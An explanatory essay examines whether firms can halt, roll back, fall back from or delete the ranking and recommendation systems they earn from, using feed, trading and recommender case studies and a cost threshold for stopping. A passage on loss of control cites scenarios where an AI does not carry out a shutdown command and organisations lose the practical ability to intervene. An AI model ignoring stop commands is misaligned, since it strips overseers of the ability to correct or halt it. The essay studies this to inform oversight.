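# Whether Firms Can Switch Off or Roll Back the Algorithms They Earn From

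## What it means to stop, roll back or replace an algorithmic system

Many firms earn their income through automated systems that make huge numbers of small decisions without a person approving each one. Social networks use software to order posts, trading firms use it to send orders to exchanges, and AI companies use models to answer customers' requests. Each firm owns its system and employs the people who run it, so it has formal power over the system, meaning the recognised right and the technical means to stop or change it. People disagree about whether such firms also have practical power, meaning they could stop or change the system in time and without losses they would find unacceptable.

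That disagreement is hard to follow because "switching off" can mean several different acts. A social media feed, the scrolling list of posts users see when they open an app, shows the differences well, and some companies with large feeds have published detailed accounts of how theirs work.

### How a ranked feed works

LinkedIn, the professional network, has about 1.2 billion members. Its feed mixes posts from a member's contacts with posts from strangers, job openings and suggested connections. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's software builds the feed. The software first gathers candidates, typically around 500 posts that the member might see. A ranking model then estimates the probability that the member will take each of several actions on each post, such as lingering on it, liking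 it, commenting or sharing. The software combines those probabilities into one score per post, using a weight for each action, then sorts the posts by score and applies some business rules to adjust the result. This must all happen within a few hundred milliseconds.

Other platforms follow much the same recipe. The Knight First Amendment Institute, in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, reconstructs the formula that Facebook introduced in 2018. At its core is a weighted sum:

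score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

The model supplies the probabilities, while Facebook's staff set the weights by hand, so they can change the ranking without changing the model. In a made-up example, a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of commenting on it, against 4% and 3% for post B. If a like counts 1 and a comment counts 5, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.19, so B comes first. If a comment counts only 1, A comes first, by 0.11 to 0.07.

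In the last step, LinkedIn updates its ranking models daily with new records of what members did with the posts they saw, so the order in which posts appear affects the data used for later training. A running feed therefore consists of candidate sources, a trained model, weights, rules and daily data on members' behaviour, and engineers can change one of these without changing the others.

### Five operations

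A firm that wants to stop such a system, or part of it, has five main options. Each one depends on preparation.

| Operation | What the firm does | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Stops the system's outputs and puts nothing in their place | A working control, and trained staff with authority to use it |
| Rollback | Replaces the running version with an earlier one | A saved version, plus the servers and data it needs |
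| Fallback | Hands the work to a simpler system or to people | A substitute that staff have tested under real load |
| Disabling one feature | Switches off one part and leaves the rest running | A separate control for that part, and software that works without it |
| Permanent deletion | Destroys the model so that nobody can run it again | A record of every copy, and a decision about what comes next |

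Automated trading offers the clearest case of a halt. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The regulation calls this "kill functionality", but it is commonly known as a kill switch, a prepared control that halts a system without a new software release. The firm needs no substitute trader, and everyone else can keep trading after its orders are cancelled. The switch is only part of the preparation. The list in *Article 14 Business continuity arrangements*, part of the same regulation as published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, includes staff training, a policy on when to use the kill function, arrangements for shutting down an algorithm, and other ways to manage outstanding orders.

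A feed can go blank when the system that orders it stops. On the evening of 17 February 2026, US time, a fault in YouTube's recommendation system kept videos from appearing on the homepage, in the app and in YouTube Music and YouTube Kids. At the worst point, visitors to the homepage saw a message inviting them to come back later, RNZ reported in *Major outage on YouTube website* (2026). The video files were intact and only the system for showing them had failed, according to Android Central's *YouTube fixes major outage that knocked the platform offline for hours* (2026). Some users could still watch videos through their subscriptions, according to FOX 13's *Is YouTube, YouTubeTV down?* (2026), but this simpler route did not replace the recommendations on the homepage. The outage was an accident, and a planned halt might go more smoothly.

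Rolling back an algorithm is simple when the step is small. Uber runs its models on a shared platform that serves more than 15 million predictions a second at peak. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* explains that each new model version starts on a small slice of traffic, and that the platform automatically restores the "last known good version" if error rates, response times or processor use cross set thresholds. Rollouts also have separate, predefined fallback plans to keep operations going. The automatic triggers measure technical health, so a person would have to decide whether to roll back a model that runs fast and without errors but treats customers badly. Many of Uber's models also retrain daily or weekly, so the last good version may be only days old and may behave almost exactly like the one it replaces.

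Going back a whole generation is harder. LinkedIn's new ranker completely replaced both the old model and the infrastructure around it. The old ranker ran on ordinary processors, while the new one runs on graphics chips and uses about 80% fewer input features. If LinkedIn had dismantled the old infrastructure, returning to the old ranker would require its servers and discarded features as well as the saved model, which would have to be updated with recent behaviour. In controlled tests, Hertel and colleagues found that members spent 2.10% more time on the feed with the new ranker than with the old one, so going back would presumably reduce that time by about 2%. Running the feed with no ranker at all would probably reduce it much more.

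Some engineers distrust fallback. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, an article by Jacob Gabrielson of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, defines it as using a different mechanism to achieve the same result, and explains why Amazon almost never relies on it. When an airport's display boards fail, for example, staff write flight details on whiteboards, which are hard to read and soon out of date, but passengers still need the information. In software, a fallback can make the failure worse. Around 2001, Amazon's website showed shipping speeds from a cache of stored answers on each web server. If the cache failed, the server queried the main database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. That took down the whole site and every Amazon fulfilment centre in the world,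 because the centres used the same database.

Gabrielson argues that faults in a rarely used fallback stay hidden until the worst moment, and that a firm that must have a fallback should run it in production as often as possible. This argument applies fully to feeds, though the particular failure at Amazon is only partly relevant. Sorting posts by date takes less computing than scoring them with a model, so a date-ordered fallback is less likely to overload the servers behind it.

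Emergency controls at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, rely on regular practice. *Defcon* (Meza, Gowda and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of switches, which Meta calls knobs, that let operators turn off less important features when demand threatens to exceed the company's computing capacity. One sample switch turns off the model that ranks comments and shows them in chronological order instead. Changes reach Meta's servers in seconds and users' phones in a couple of minutes. Operators can act in stages, which aim to cut a product's computing demand by 5%, 10% and 20%. On 27 October 2022, they used the mildest stage during a surge on Facebook, moved to the next stage forty minutes later, and restored all the features once the surge passed.

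To maintain this readiness, Meta runs a test on all users every quarter, drills its emergency staff with mock incidents, and holds monthly meetings to keep product teams interested. It also measures how the switches affect use. One switch had a small effect, reducing user interactions (such as comments, reactions and posts) by 1.82% and time in the app by 0.36%. But with all of one product's switches on at the strongest stage, interactions fell by 5% and time in the app by 11%. Meta's engineers chose features that the product could do without, and kept its core functions running. Defcon is therefore good evidence that a large firm can disable parts of a service quickly, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same with the main ranking of a feed.

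Permanent deletion differs from the other four operations because it cannot be undone. Firms routinely delete models they no longer use. *Uber continuous deployment*, published by Machine Learning at Scale, describes how Uber makes its engineers set an expiry date for every model they deploy, so that unused models do not pile up and take memory. Retiring an idle model causes almost no disruption, but a firm that deletes a model serving customers must halt the service, restore another version or bring in a substitute. Deletion can also destroy the saved copy needed for a later rollback, so a firm that clears its archive too eagerly can lose that option without noticing.

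### Why switching off usually means substituting

When a trading firm's system stops, nobody needs that firm's orders to be in the market, but people who open a feed still need posts to appear in some order. When a platform "turns off the algorithm", it normally switches to a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

Writers disagree about whether a chronological feed is an algorithm. The Knight First Amendment Institute says it is not, reserving "algorithmic" for feeds that predict what a user will engage with. Brookings, in *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?*, treats newest-first order as a recommendation algorithm, the one behind the first generation of social feeds. The Brookings usage suits the question of stopping better, because a platform that sorts by date is still choosing what to show. Date order favours accounts that post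 often and users who log in at the right hour, and it leaves a person who follows nobody with an empty page. Instagram reported that its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016, so the rule that sets the order also determines what most people see.

There are also many options between a modern ranking model and a purely chronological feed. Around 2010, Facebook ordered its feed by a short formula that engineers wrote by hand. It multiplied a measure of the user's closeness to the poster by a weight for the type of post, and lowered the score as the post aged. This produced a roughly newest-first feed, with exceptions for close friends. A similar rule could serve as a fallback today. A claim that a firm can or cannot "switch off" its feed therefore means little until someone specifies what would replace it. Researchers have tested one replacement, the chronological feed, in experiments.

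### When income depends on the system

A system is revenue-critical if its absence would noticeably cut the firm's income within hours or weeks. Many systems don't meet this definition. For example, few advertisers would notice if Facebook ranked comments by date for a morning.

A firm can depend directly on an algorithm, when the algorithm itself sets the price, places the advert or makes the trade that earns money. The main feed on X, formerly Twitter, partly fits this description. xAI's *X algorithm* (2026), the published code for that feed, includes a component for adverts alongside the parts that find and rank posts. Elon Musk had promised that the release would cover the code for recommending both unpaid and advertising posts, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). If the whole pipeline stopped, the adverts would presumably stop too, and X would immediately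 start losing advertising revenue.

A firm depends on an algorithmic system indirectly when the system earns money by keeping users coming back. Platforms train their feeds to predict engagement, measured by clicks, likes and viewing time. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, they do this because no platform can measure how one post affects a user's loyalty next year, but it can see at once whether the user clicked. Engagement is a proxy for the larger goal because an engaged user is more likely to return and see more adverts. Damage to this source of income builds slowly, as people open the app a little less often, so short tests can miss it. Meta's small trials of its switches ran from fifteen minutes to a day and a half, which was long enough to detect people leaving early but too short to show whether they would have gradually stopped using the app over a month.

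The same feed can show both kinds of dependence, depending on which operation the firm chooses. Halting the feed removes the advertising space along with the posts, while falling back to chronological order keeps the space but may reduce the number of people who come back to look at it.

### Three questions

Arguments about whether firms can stop the systems they earn from tend to treat three questions as one, even though their answers can differ for the same system.

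1. Can the firm stop the system? This depends on controls, saved versions, substitutes and people with the authority to act. Meta can disable a feature in seconds, while the failure of YouTube's recommender left the homepage without videos for a time.
2. What does stopping cost, and who bears the cost? Some of it falls on the firm as lost income. The rest may fall on users, advertisers, people who make a living from their posts, or other businesses whose software relies on the service.
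3. Does stopping bring back the earlier state? Operators can restore old code exactly. But users and creators adapt to a ranked feed while it runs, and the data they leave behind trains its successors, so an old model may return to an audience that has changed.

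## The argument that the power to switch off is unusable

Writers who doubt that firms can stop the systems they earn from usually concede that a stop control exists. They point to what stopping costs, and conclude from the cost that the firm cannot really stop. For a firm with a revenue-critical system, the argument has five premises:

1. The firm would lose much of its income without the system.
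2. Other systems depend on it.
3. Users expect it.
4. No adequate substitute remains.
5. A power that costs more to use than its holder will accept is no real power.

If all five are true, the argument goes, the firm's formal power over the system is empty.

The first four premises are factual claims about a particular system at a particular time. A social platform might meet all four, while a trading firm might meet only the first, since other traders carry on when its orders disappear. Even where all four hold, they show only that stopping is expensive. The fifth premise needs the most scrutiny because it has to establish that a firm is powerless to stop when stopping is expensive.

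### Who has argued this way

The argument combines claims from different writers, and some of the claims are fifty years old. Most of these writers were discussing society's dependence on machines rather than any particular firm.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that a computer becomes indispensable once nobody can remove it "without fatally impairing the whole structure" around it. He called this "virtually a tautology", but thought it a useful reminder that bringing computers into some activities may be an irreversible commitment. *ELIZA'S WORLD* (Carr, 2008) quotes the passage at length.

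Weizenbaum's definition of "indispensable" is a tautology, so it doesn't help us identify which systems are indispensable. Its standard, fatal impairment, is also very demanding. A platform that ran on a date-ordered feed for a month would lose income but would be far from fatally impaired. He added that post-war society had not needed computers to survive, and that they became essential only to the form of society they had helped to shape. Something similar is true of firms. Facebook once supported itself with its short handwritten formula, though perhaps it could not do so with today's payroll and share price.

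Dependence spreads because a technology works only if people rearrange its surroundings to suit it, a requirement that Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, calls the technological imperative. Cars need factories, repair shops, fuel supplies and highways, and each of those has needs of its own. Winner, a political theorist, called it "almost pure fantasy" to think, as the nuclear chemist Glenn Seaborg and others did, that humans can tear down or modify technology at will because they built it. He wrote that people who rely for their existence on systems they neither understand nor control "are not at liberty to change" them.

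That description fits a shopkeeper who sells through a platform, and cannot change its ranking, much better than it fits the platform's owner, who can change the ranking if it accepts some loss. Winner himself thought disconnection was possible. He proposed that people temporarily unplug selected technologies to learn what they depend on. He expected chaos and confusion at first, and wanted observers to treat it as data. Meta's quarterly tests of its feature switches are a milder, corporate version of the same exercise.

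David Collingridge added the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2018). By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, and people often cite it as a reason for despair.

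Collingridge treated the dilemma of control as a design problem. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe the parts of his work that later writers tend to skip. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost" and looked for ways to keep it low. He recommended keeping several options open, preferring options with low fixed costs, and choosing technologies whose errors people can find quickly and fix cheaply. His case studies included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, which combine features such as long lead times, huge units and specialised infrastructure. A modern ranking model also needs specialised infrastructure, but LinkedIn updates its models every day.

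*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) argues that the dilemma also depends on assumptions about time, knowledge and the power of the people involved. The assumption about knowledge is weaker for software firms, because they can release a change to a small share of users and see what happens, which nobody can do with a dam. But the dilemma still mostly applies to harms that appear only when everyone uses the system, such as a gradual change in what people choose to post, because a small test won't reveal them.

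Users may be attached to ranked feeds partly because they have had them for years. Collingridge described a similar process in energy supply, which he called the hedging circle. Suppliers build enough capacity for the demand they forecast, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the forecast comes true. Users would still be annoyed on the day of a halt, but a firm that helped create their expectations can probably change them over time.

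*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), provides the best modern support for the premise that no substitute remains. It describes "anticipatory disinvestment": when firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they stop investing in the human skills it requires, which makes the takeover more likely. A human fallback can therefore weaken before the automated system is ready. Competition adds to the pressure, because companies that keep strict human oversight may lose ground to rivals that give AI more control. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that the more value a limit on AI sacrifices, the harder companies will try to get around it.

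Their closest parallel to an empty formal power is a democracy whose procedures survive but lose their meaning. But they are writing about whole economies, cultures and states, which nobody has the power to switch off, and they believe that people can still intervene. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. An inquiry into whether firms can interrupt their own systems has to leave out that assumption, because it would settle the answer in advance.

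Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, come closest to the argument as it applies to a single organisation. They write that an organisation may keep its legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly difficult to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They don't think this is inevitable, because independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested procedures for switching over all make an interruption less disruptive. On their account, firms bring about this lack of an alternative and can often remedy it.

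### Is a power that costs too much still a power?

In one sense the fifth premise is true by definition, since practical power requires an acceptable cost. But the argument concludes that the formal power is empty, which is a stronger claim.

Philosophers have long discussed whether an option that would mean a heavy loss is still an option. Aristotle's example was a ship's captain who throws the cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody wants to lose cargo, but the captain chooses to and could have kept it, so Aristotle counted the act as closer to voluntary than involuntary. A firm's revenue is comparable to the cargo, whose value explains why captains rarely throw it overboard but doesn't affect whether they can.

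A halt can be so costly that a firm is in effect unable to carry it out. The firm could switch the algorithm off, but it would run out of cash before it could restart. A small company with a single product might run out within days, while a large platform would presumably have far more cash than it needed to survive a stop of a few hours.

The cost a firm "will not accept" also depends on the harm it is trying to stop. A bank that would never give up $100 million to correct a slightly unfair ranking of its savings products might give it up at once if the same software began emptying customers' accounts. The premise therefore needs to specify the harm for which the cost is too high. The conclusion then narrows from "no real power" to "no usable power against harms below a certain size", and a firm can estimate that size.

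Economists have a different account of how people with the right to decide lose control of decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. The boss picks her own favourite if she is informed, but otherwise approves whatever an informed subordinate suggests, because she might pick something worse herself. The subordinate therefore makes the real decision with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

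Suppose a busy executive has a 10% chance of understanding a change to a ranking system, while the engineers have a 90% chance. The executive then decides 10% of cases and the engineers decide 81%. In the remaining 9%, nobody knows enough to decide, so nothing happens. Overload and urgency make this worse by leaving the executive less time to learn. Weizenbaum had a similar worry. *The Limits of Computation*, which draws on his work, describes systems that people built to aid their judgment and that became indispensable even though they had outgrown their users' understanding.

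The boss in the model can always reverse the subordinate's decision, so her formal power is not empty. She holds back because she knows too little, and if she learns more, she regains real authority without any change in her rights. The model also leaves out the cost of switching off, which is central to the argument that the power is unusable. Aghion and Tirole's boss can always choose no project, which yields zero, whereas a platform that turns off its feed starts losing money immediately. Their theory explains well why executives may not know when to stop a system, but it gives no reason to think they would be unable to stop it if they did know.

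The best defence of the fifth premise comes from game theory. A threat is credible if carrying it out would be the threatener's best choice when the time came. For example, the head of a platform might warn the team running its feed that she will switch the feed off if complaints about harmful posts pass a certain limit. The team earns bonuses for engagement, so it would rather ignore the limit. If a halt would cost the company far more than the complaints do, she would back down, so the team can disregard her warning from the start, even though she still has the power to switch the feed off.

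Much power depends on what other people expect, so a firm that cannot credibly threaten to switch off an algorithm has lost an important part of its power. It can still switch the algorithm off, though, and it can rebuild its credibility by deciding in advance when it will do so. Uber's rollbacks, for example, are automatic, so nobody has a chance to back down. But automatic triggers also fire on false alarms, so they are much better suited to responses that cost the firm little than to expensive ones.

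### "Cannot" and "will not"

When a firm says that it couldn't stop its system, it may mean that the controls didn't work, or that they worked but nobody was willing to accept the consequences of using them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two. It uses a method from safety engineering that models a system as a loop in which a controller sends commands and receives feedback. In some of its scenarios, a command arrives too late or the AI does not carry it out. In another, the controllers can see that they should take the system offline but are unwilling to.

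They attribute that unwillingness to several kinds of dependence:

- **Economic:** the organisation relies on the system for revenue or a competitive edge.
- **Operational:** taking it offline would disrupt important services.
- **Political:** powerful people have invested in the system and resist limits on it.
- **Psychological:** decision-makers have staked money and reputation on the project, and find it hard to admit that anything is wrong.

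Only the economic and operational kinds appear clearly in the five premises. The other two can keep a harmful system running even when stopping it would be cheap.

The difference matters for responsibility. If the controls don't work, nobody is at fault for failing to use them that day, although somebody may be at fault for letting them decay. A firm that scraps the servers for its old ranker to save money, for example, has chosen to give up the ability to go back to it. If the controls do work and managers decline to use them, the managers are responsible for the harm that continues. They may have a good justification, perhaps that a halt would have hurt more people than it helped, but other people can examine that justification and reject it. Firms have an obvious incentive to say "We couldn't stop it" to avoid that scrutiny.

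The remedies differ too. A firm that cannot stop its algorithm needs saved versions, working controls and practice in using them. If a firm is able to stop but unwilling, it may already have all of these, and another kill switch would change nothing. It needs a reason to act, such as liability for the harm, or an outsider with the authority to order a stop. Such an order works only if the firm has kept the means to obey it. Regulators therefore have good reason to preserve a firm's formal power to switch off, even when they find that it has no practical power to do so.

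A firm that is unwilling to switch off a system can, over time, become unable to. Managers who never expect to stop the system have little reason to pay for a fallback, so they cut it, and the firm loses the skills and servers the fallback needs. This is the disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, on the scale of one company. An outsider who sees only the result would find a firm that cannot stop the system, and might miss that for years it could have.

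### A rule for deciding when to stop

If usable power depends on the size of the harm, it helps to work out where the line falls. A firm that cares only about its own losses should stop a system when

*p* × *s* × *h* × *T* > *d* × *R* × *T* + *K*

The left side is the loss the firm can expect to avoid by stopping. Here *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *h* is the harm per hour if it is, *s* is the share of that harm the firm itself bears, and *T* is the number of hours the system stays off. The right side is the cost of stopping. *R* is revenue per hour, *d* is the share of revenue lost during the stop, and *K* is the one-off cost of restarting. The rule assumes that stopping ends the harm. Rearranged, it gives the smallest hourly harm that justifies a stop:

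*h* > (*d* × *R* + *K* ÷ *T*) ÷ (*p* × *s*)

In a purely hypothetical example, a firm earns $10 million an hour, would need to stop its system for ten hours, and would pay $2 million to restart it. Its engineers think there is a 30% chance that the alarm is real. The firm can halt the system, which loses all the revenue, or switch to a fallback that loses 12% of it.

| Response | Cost of a ten-hour stop | Hourly harm needed if the firm bears all of it | Hourly harm needed if the firm bears a tenth |
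|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt | $102 million | $34 million | $340 million |
| Fallback | $14 million | About $4.7 million | About $47 million |

With a fallback, the power to stop is usable against harms about one-seventh as large as without one. Both responses rely on the same legal rights, and the alarm is equally doubtful in both. The premise that no substitute remains therefore matters more than the premise about lost income, because a firm that earns enormous sums from a system can still lose little by stopping it if the substitute is good. The 12% used here is only a placeholder, and how much real platforms lose when they switch to something simpler has to be measured.

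The share of harm the firm bears matters even more in this example. Suppose the true harm is $20 million an hour and the firm bears a tenth of it. Over ten hours the expected harm is $60 million, more than four times the $14 million cost of the fallback. But the firm's own expected share is only $6 million, so it keeps the system running. It could stop the system, but it saves money by letting other people absorb the damage. If a liability law raised its share to a half, its expected loss would rise to $30 million and it would switch to the fallback, though it still wouldn't choose a full halt.

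On the same figures, if the firm bears half of that harm, it cannot credibly threaten to halt completely, since it would spend $102 million to avoid a $30 million loss. It can still credibly threaten to use the fallback. A regulator setting the level of liability would also have to count the losses a stop would cause users and other businesses, which the firm leaves out of its own calculation. Full liability for harm with no allowance for those losses could make the firm stop too readily.

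Better detection and regular practice help as well. If the engineers raised their confidence in the alarm from 30% to 90%, the fallback would be worth using against harms of about $1.6 million an hour, assuming the firm bears all of the harm. Restart costs matter most for short stops, because the firm has fewer hours to spread them over. At 30% confidence, the threshold for a one-hour switch to the fallback is about $10.7 million an hour. If rehearsals cut the restart cost from $2 million to $200,000, the threshold falls to about $4.7 million an hour, the same as for the ten-hour stop.

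Some of these inputs are easy to get wrong. The people who built the system often estimate the chance that an alarm is real, and the psychological dependence that Barrett and colleagues describe would lower their estimate. Lost revenue overstates the cost of a stop if customers only postpone their purchases, and understates it if they leave for good.

The weakest assumption is that stopping ends the harm. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that once people or other systems have acted on harmful outputs, stopping the source may prevent further damage but leave the earlier consequences in place. If a stop prevented only half of the continuing harm, every threshold in the table would double.

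## How much income depends on ranking and recommendation

To decide whether to stop an algorithm, a firm needs to know how much revenue it would lose by running a simpler one. The figures that firms publish usually don't measure this loss. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing at Netflix, the video-streaming company. Members watched about 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026. Netflix would not necessarily lose most of those hours if it switched its recommender off, because a person who clicks on a recommended show might have found it, or something else to watch, without help.

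The 80% is an attributed share, which counts everything that passes through the recommender. A decision to switch off the recommender depends on the causal share, which is the part that would disappear without it and is usually much smaller.

### Clicks that would have happened anyway

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) distinguishes causal clicks, which lead to pages the shopper would not otherwise have visited, from convenience clicks, which only save the shopper some effort. For example, a shopper looking at winter gloves on Amazon might click on a hat recommended beside them. Someone buying winter clothes might well have searched for a hat next, so this may be a convenience click, but a simple count would include it among the visits the recommender caused.

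To tell the two apart, they studied nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million users. They looked for products whose traffic jumped at least fivefold in a day while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed fairly steady. A mention on television might do this, by sending a crowd to one book without raising interest in the others on its page. If some of the crowd then clicks on the other books, the recommendations probably caused those clicks. The calculation is simple:

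causal click rate = extra recommendation clicks ÷ extra visits

In a made-up example, a book's page normally gets 100 visits and 12 recommendation clicks a day, and a television mention raises these to 600 visits and 27 clicks. The 500 extra visits bring 15 extra clicks, a causal rate of 3%. At that rate, recommendations cause only 3 of the usual 12 clicks. The other 9 come from visitors who would have found the recommended product anyway and clicked for convenience.

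Sharma and colleagues studied more than 4,000 products on Amazon and estimated a causal click-through rate of about 3%. At most a quarter of clicks on recommendations led to visits that would not have happened otherwise. Recommendations accounted for about 30% of visits to product pages, so they caused roughly 8% of all visits. This is probably an overestimate, because shoppers would search harder if Amazon removed every recommendation at once. The paper also cites a randomised test on a Latin American shopping site, in which recommendations raised page views per user by 5% to 9%.

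Their method could not measure purchases, and it covered only the "Customers who bought this also bought" list, which isn't personalized. A personalized recommender might cause a larger share of the activity that passes through it.

### Ten years of progress at Netflix

The best-known estimate of a personalised recommender's value is now mainly of historical interest. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), who both worked for Netflix, wrote in *The Netflix Recommender System* that personalisation and recommendations together saved the company more than $1 billion a year, at a time when it had about 65 million members. They reasoned that good suggestions had reduced monthly cancellations by several percentage points over the years, so Netflix kept subscribers longer and had to recruit fewer replacements. They didn't publish the calculation, and Netflix has since moved to newer algorithms.

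A more recent study is much more detailed. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used 35 days of viewing records from early 2025, covering about two million US members and roughly 7,000 titles. Netflix employed or paid all of them. They built a choice model, a statistical description of how people pick one option from many. In the model, each member either picks one title a day or watches nothing. A title's appeal has three parts:

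appeal = match with the member's tastes + bonus if recommended + random variation

The model infers a member's tastes from what they have already watched, and the bonus depends on where the title appears on the homepage. If *v* is a title's appeal without the random part, the chance that the member picks title A is

P(A) = exp(*v*A) ÷ (1 + exp(*v*A) + exp(*v*B) + …)

The 1 represents the option of watching nothing. Suppose there are only two titles, each with *v* = −2, and a recommendation raises *v* by 1. With no recommendations, the member has a 10.7% chance of watching each. If Netflix recommends A, A's chance rises to 24.5% and B's falls to 9.0%. The chance that the member watches anything rises by 12.2 percentage points, which is less than A's gain of 13.8 because some of that gain comes from B. Adding up the gains to each title from being recommended would therefore overstate how much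 recommendations increase total viewing on Netflix.

The effect of a recommendation is hard to separate from taste, because Netflix recommends titles to people who will probably like them anyway. To do this, Zielnicki and colleagues built a model using the random variation that Netflix adds to its recommendations to learn what members like. They then checked the model against a separate randomised experiment with eight groups of about a million members each. For five weeks, Netflix showed each group more of one kind of title, such as films or unscripted shows, and less of the rest. The model's predictions of what viewers would do instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did, and an R² of 0.73.

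The fit is good, but the experiment changed the homepage only about as much as Netflix's routine tests do. Replacing the entire recommender is a far bigger change, so the estimates below depend more on the model's assumptions.

| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
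| Matrix factorization, the method of about 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |

Engagement here means the chance that a member watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of each title's squared share of viewing, so it rises when fewer titles account for more of the viewing. Matrix factorization predicts a member's tastes from patterns in who watched what, so it is still a form of personalisation.

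If Netflix went back to a personalised model from ten years ago, it would lose a third as much engagement as it would by replacing personalisation with a popularity list. An old personalised model is therefore a much better fallback than a popularity list, provided the firm can still run it. Even random suggestions would preserve 84% of engagement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that 80% of viewing depends on the recommender.

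Netflix's internal estimates imply that even a 4% loss would cost about as much as the company would have lost in 2015 by replacing matrix factorization with a popularity list. Aridor and colleagues equate that 2015 loss with the old figure of more than $1 billion. Even if Netflix could bear the cost, makers of less popular titles would lose viewers under either method.

Some of the study's simplifications make the losses look too large, and others make them look too small. The matrix factorization model was a plain, untuned version, so a carefully maintained old system would probably do better. But the bonus for a recommended title reflects members' trust in today's recommendations. That trust would probably fall after a few weeks of poor suggestions, so Zielnicki and colleagues consider their estimates likely lower bounds. The simulations also left the "continue watching" row alone, so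 members could still go straight back to a series they had started.

### Why good targeting looks even better than it is

Zielnicki and colleagues also found that members who received a recommendation for a title were far more likely to watch it than average members who did not. The researchers split this difference into three parts. The numbers below are illustrative but roughly match the proportions in the study.

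| Group of 10,000 members | Viewers if Netflix doesn't recommend the title | Viewers if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Average members | 1 | 3 |
| Members Netflix would choose for the title | 16 | 30 |

The gap between 30 viewers and 1 is 29. Fifteen of those viewers come from *selection*, because the chosen members were already more likely to watch the title. Two come from *exposure*, the viewers a recommendation adds among average members. The other 12 come from *targeting*, because a recommendation adds 14 viewers among the chosen members and only 2 among average ones. In the study itself, selection accounted for 51.3% of the gap, exposure for 6.8% and targeting for 41.9%.

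Selection resembles the convenience clicks on Amazon, since both credit the recommender with activity that would have happened anyway. Targeting's large share helps explain why Netflix would lose much less by switching to matrix factorization than by recommending random titles. Matrix factorization still reaches many of the people who will respond to a recommendation, while random recommendations can increase viewing only through exposure.

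### The cost of a short rollback

Netflix has measured how much viewing it loses by running a slightly older recommender. In a test of 8.56 million subscribers, it kept some members on the same version of the system for 60 days from February to April 2025, while others received every update. Aridor and colleagues found that the updates raised hours watched by 0.37%, plays by 0.62%, and the number of days on which a member watched something by 0.21%. A rollback of two months or less would therefore have reduced Netflix's viewing by well under 1%.

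Netflix periodically runs tests like this, so it keeps an old version working beside the new one for weeks at a time. That is good evidence that it could roll back to a recent version, although the tests involve only a small fraction of its members.

The 0.21% gain is about 5% of the ten-year gap of 4%, though two months is less than 2% of ten years. If Netflix had always improved at this pace, the gap would be about three times as large. Perhaps 2025 was an unusually good year, or some gains fade or overlap with later ones. The model's estimate of the loss from using the old method may also be too low.

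Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, has reported a similarly small gain. According to PPC Land, a new search-ranking system raised sales value by 0.36% and purchases by 0.12% in a 41-day test. Alibaba and Netflix both supplied their own figures, and companies have more reason to publicise updates that worked than ones that didn't. Still, a loss of this size from rolling back a single update would rarely justify leaving a harmful version running.

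### Alibaba's 81% loss

Another experiment at Alibaba seems to contradict all this. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, studied 555,800 customers who saw the recommendations on the company's homepage. For a random half of them, the algorithm could not use personal data, such as age or past purchases, so it recommended popular products instead. Click-through, the share of displayed products that customers clicked on, fell by 75.3% and sales value by 81.1%, according to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun works.

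The 81% fall covers only purchases made through the homepage recommendations, not total sales. USC Marshall's summary, *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), describes it as a fall in the affected customers' purchases, without saying where they made them. In *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) also counted what the same customers bought through the search box.

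| Average per customer | With personal data | Without personal data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales value, homepage recommendations | 1.363 | 0.257 | −81.1% |
| Sales value, search | 9.109 | 9.693 | +6.4% |
| Sales value, both together | 10.472 | 9.950 | −5.0% |
| Orders, both together | 0.128 | 0.117 | −9.0% |

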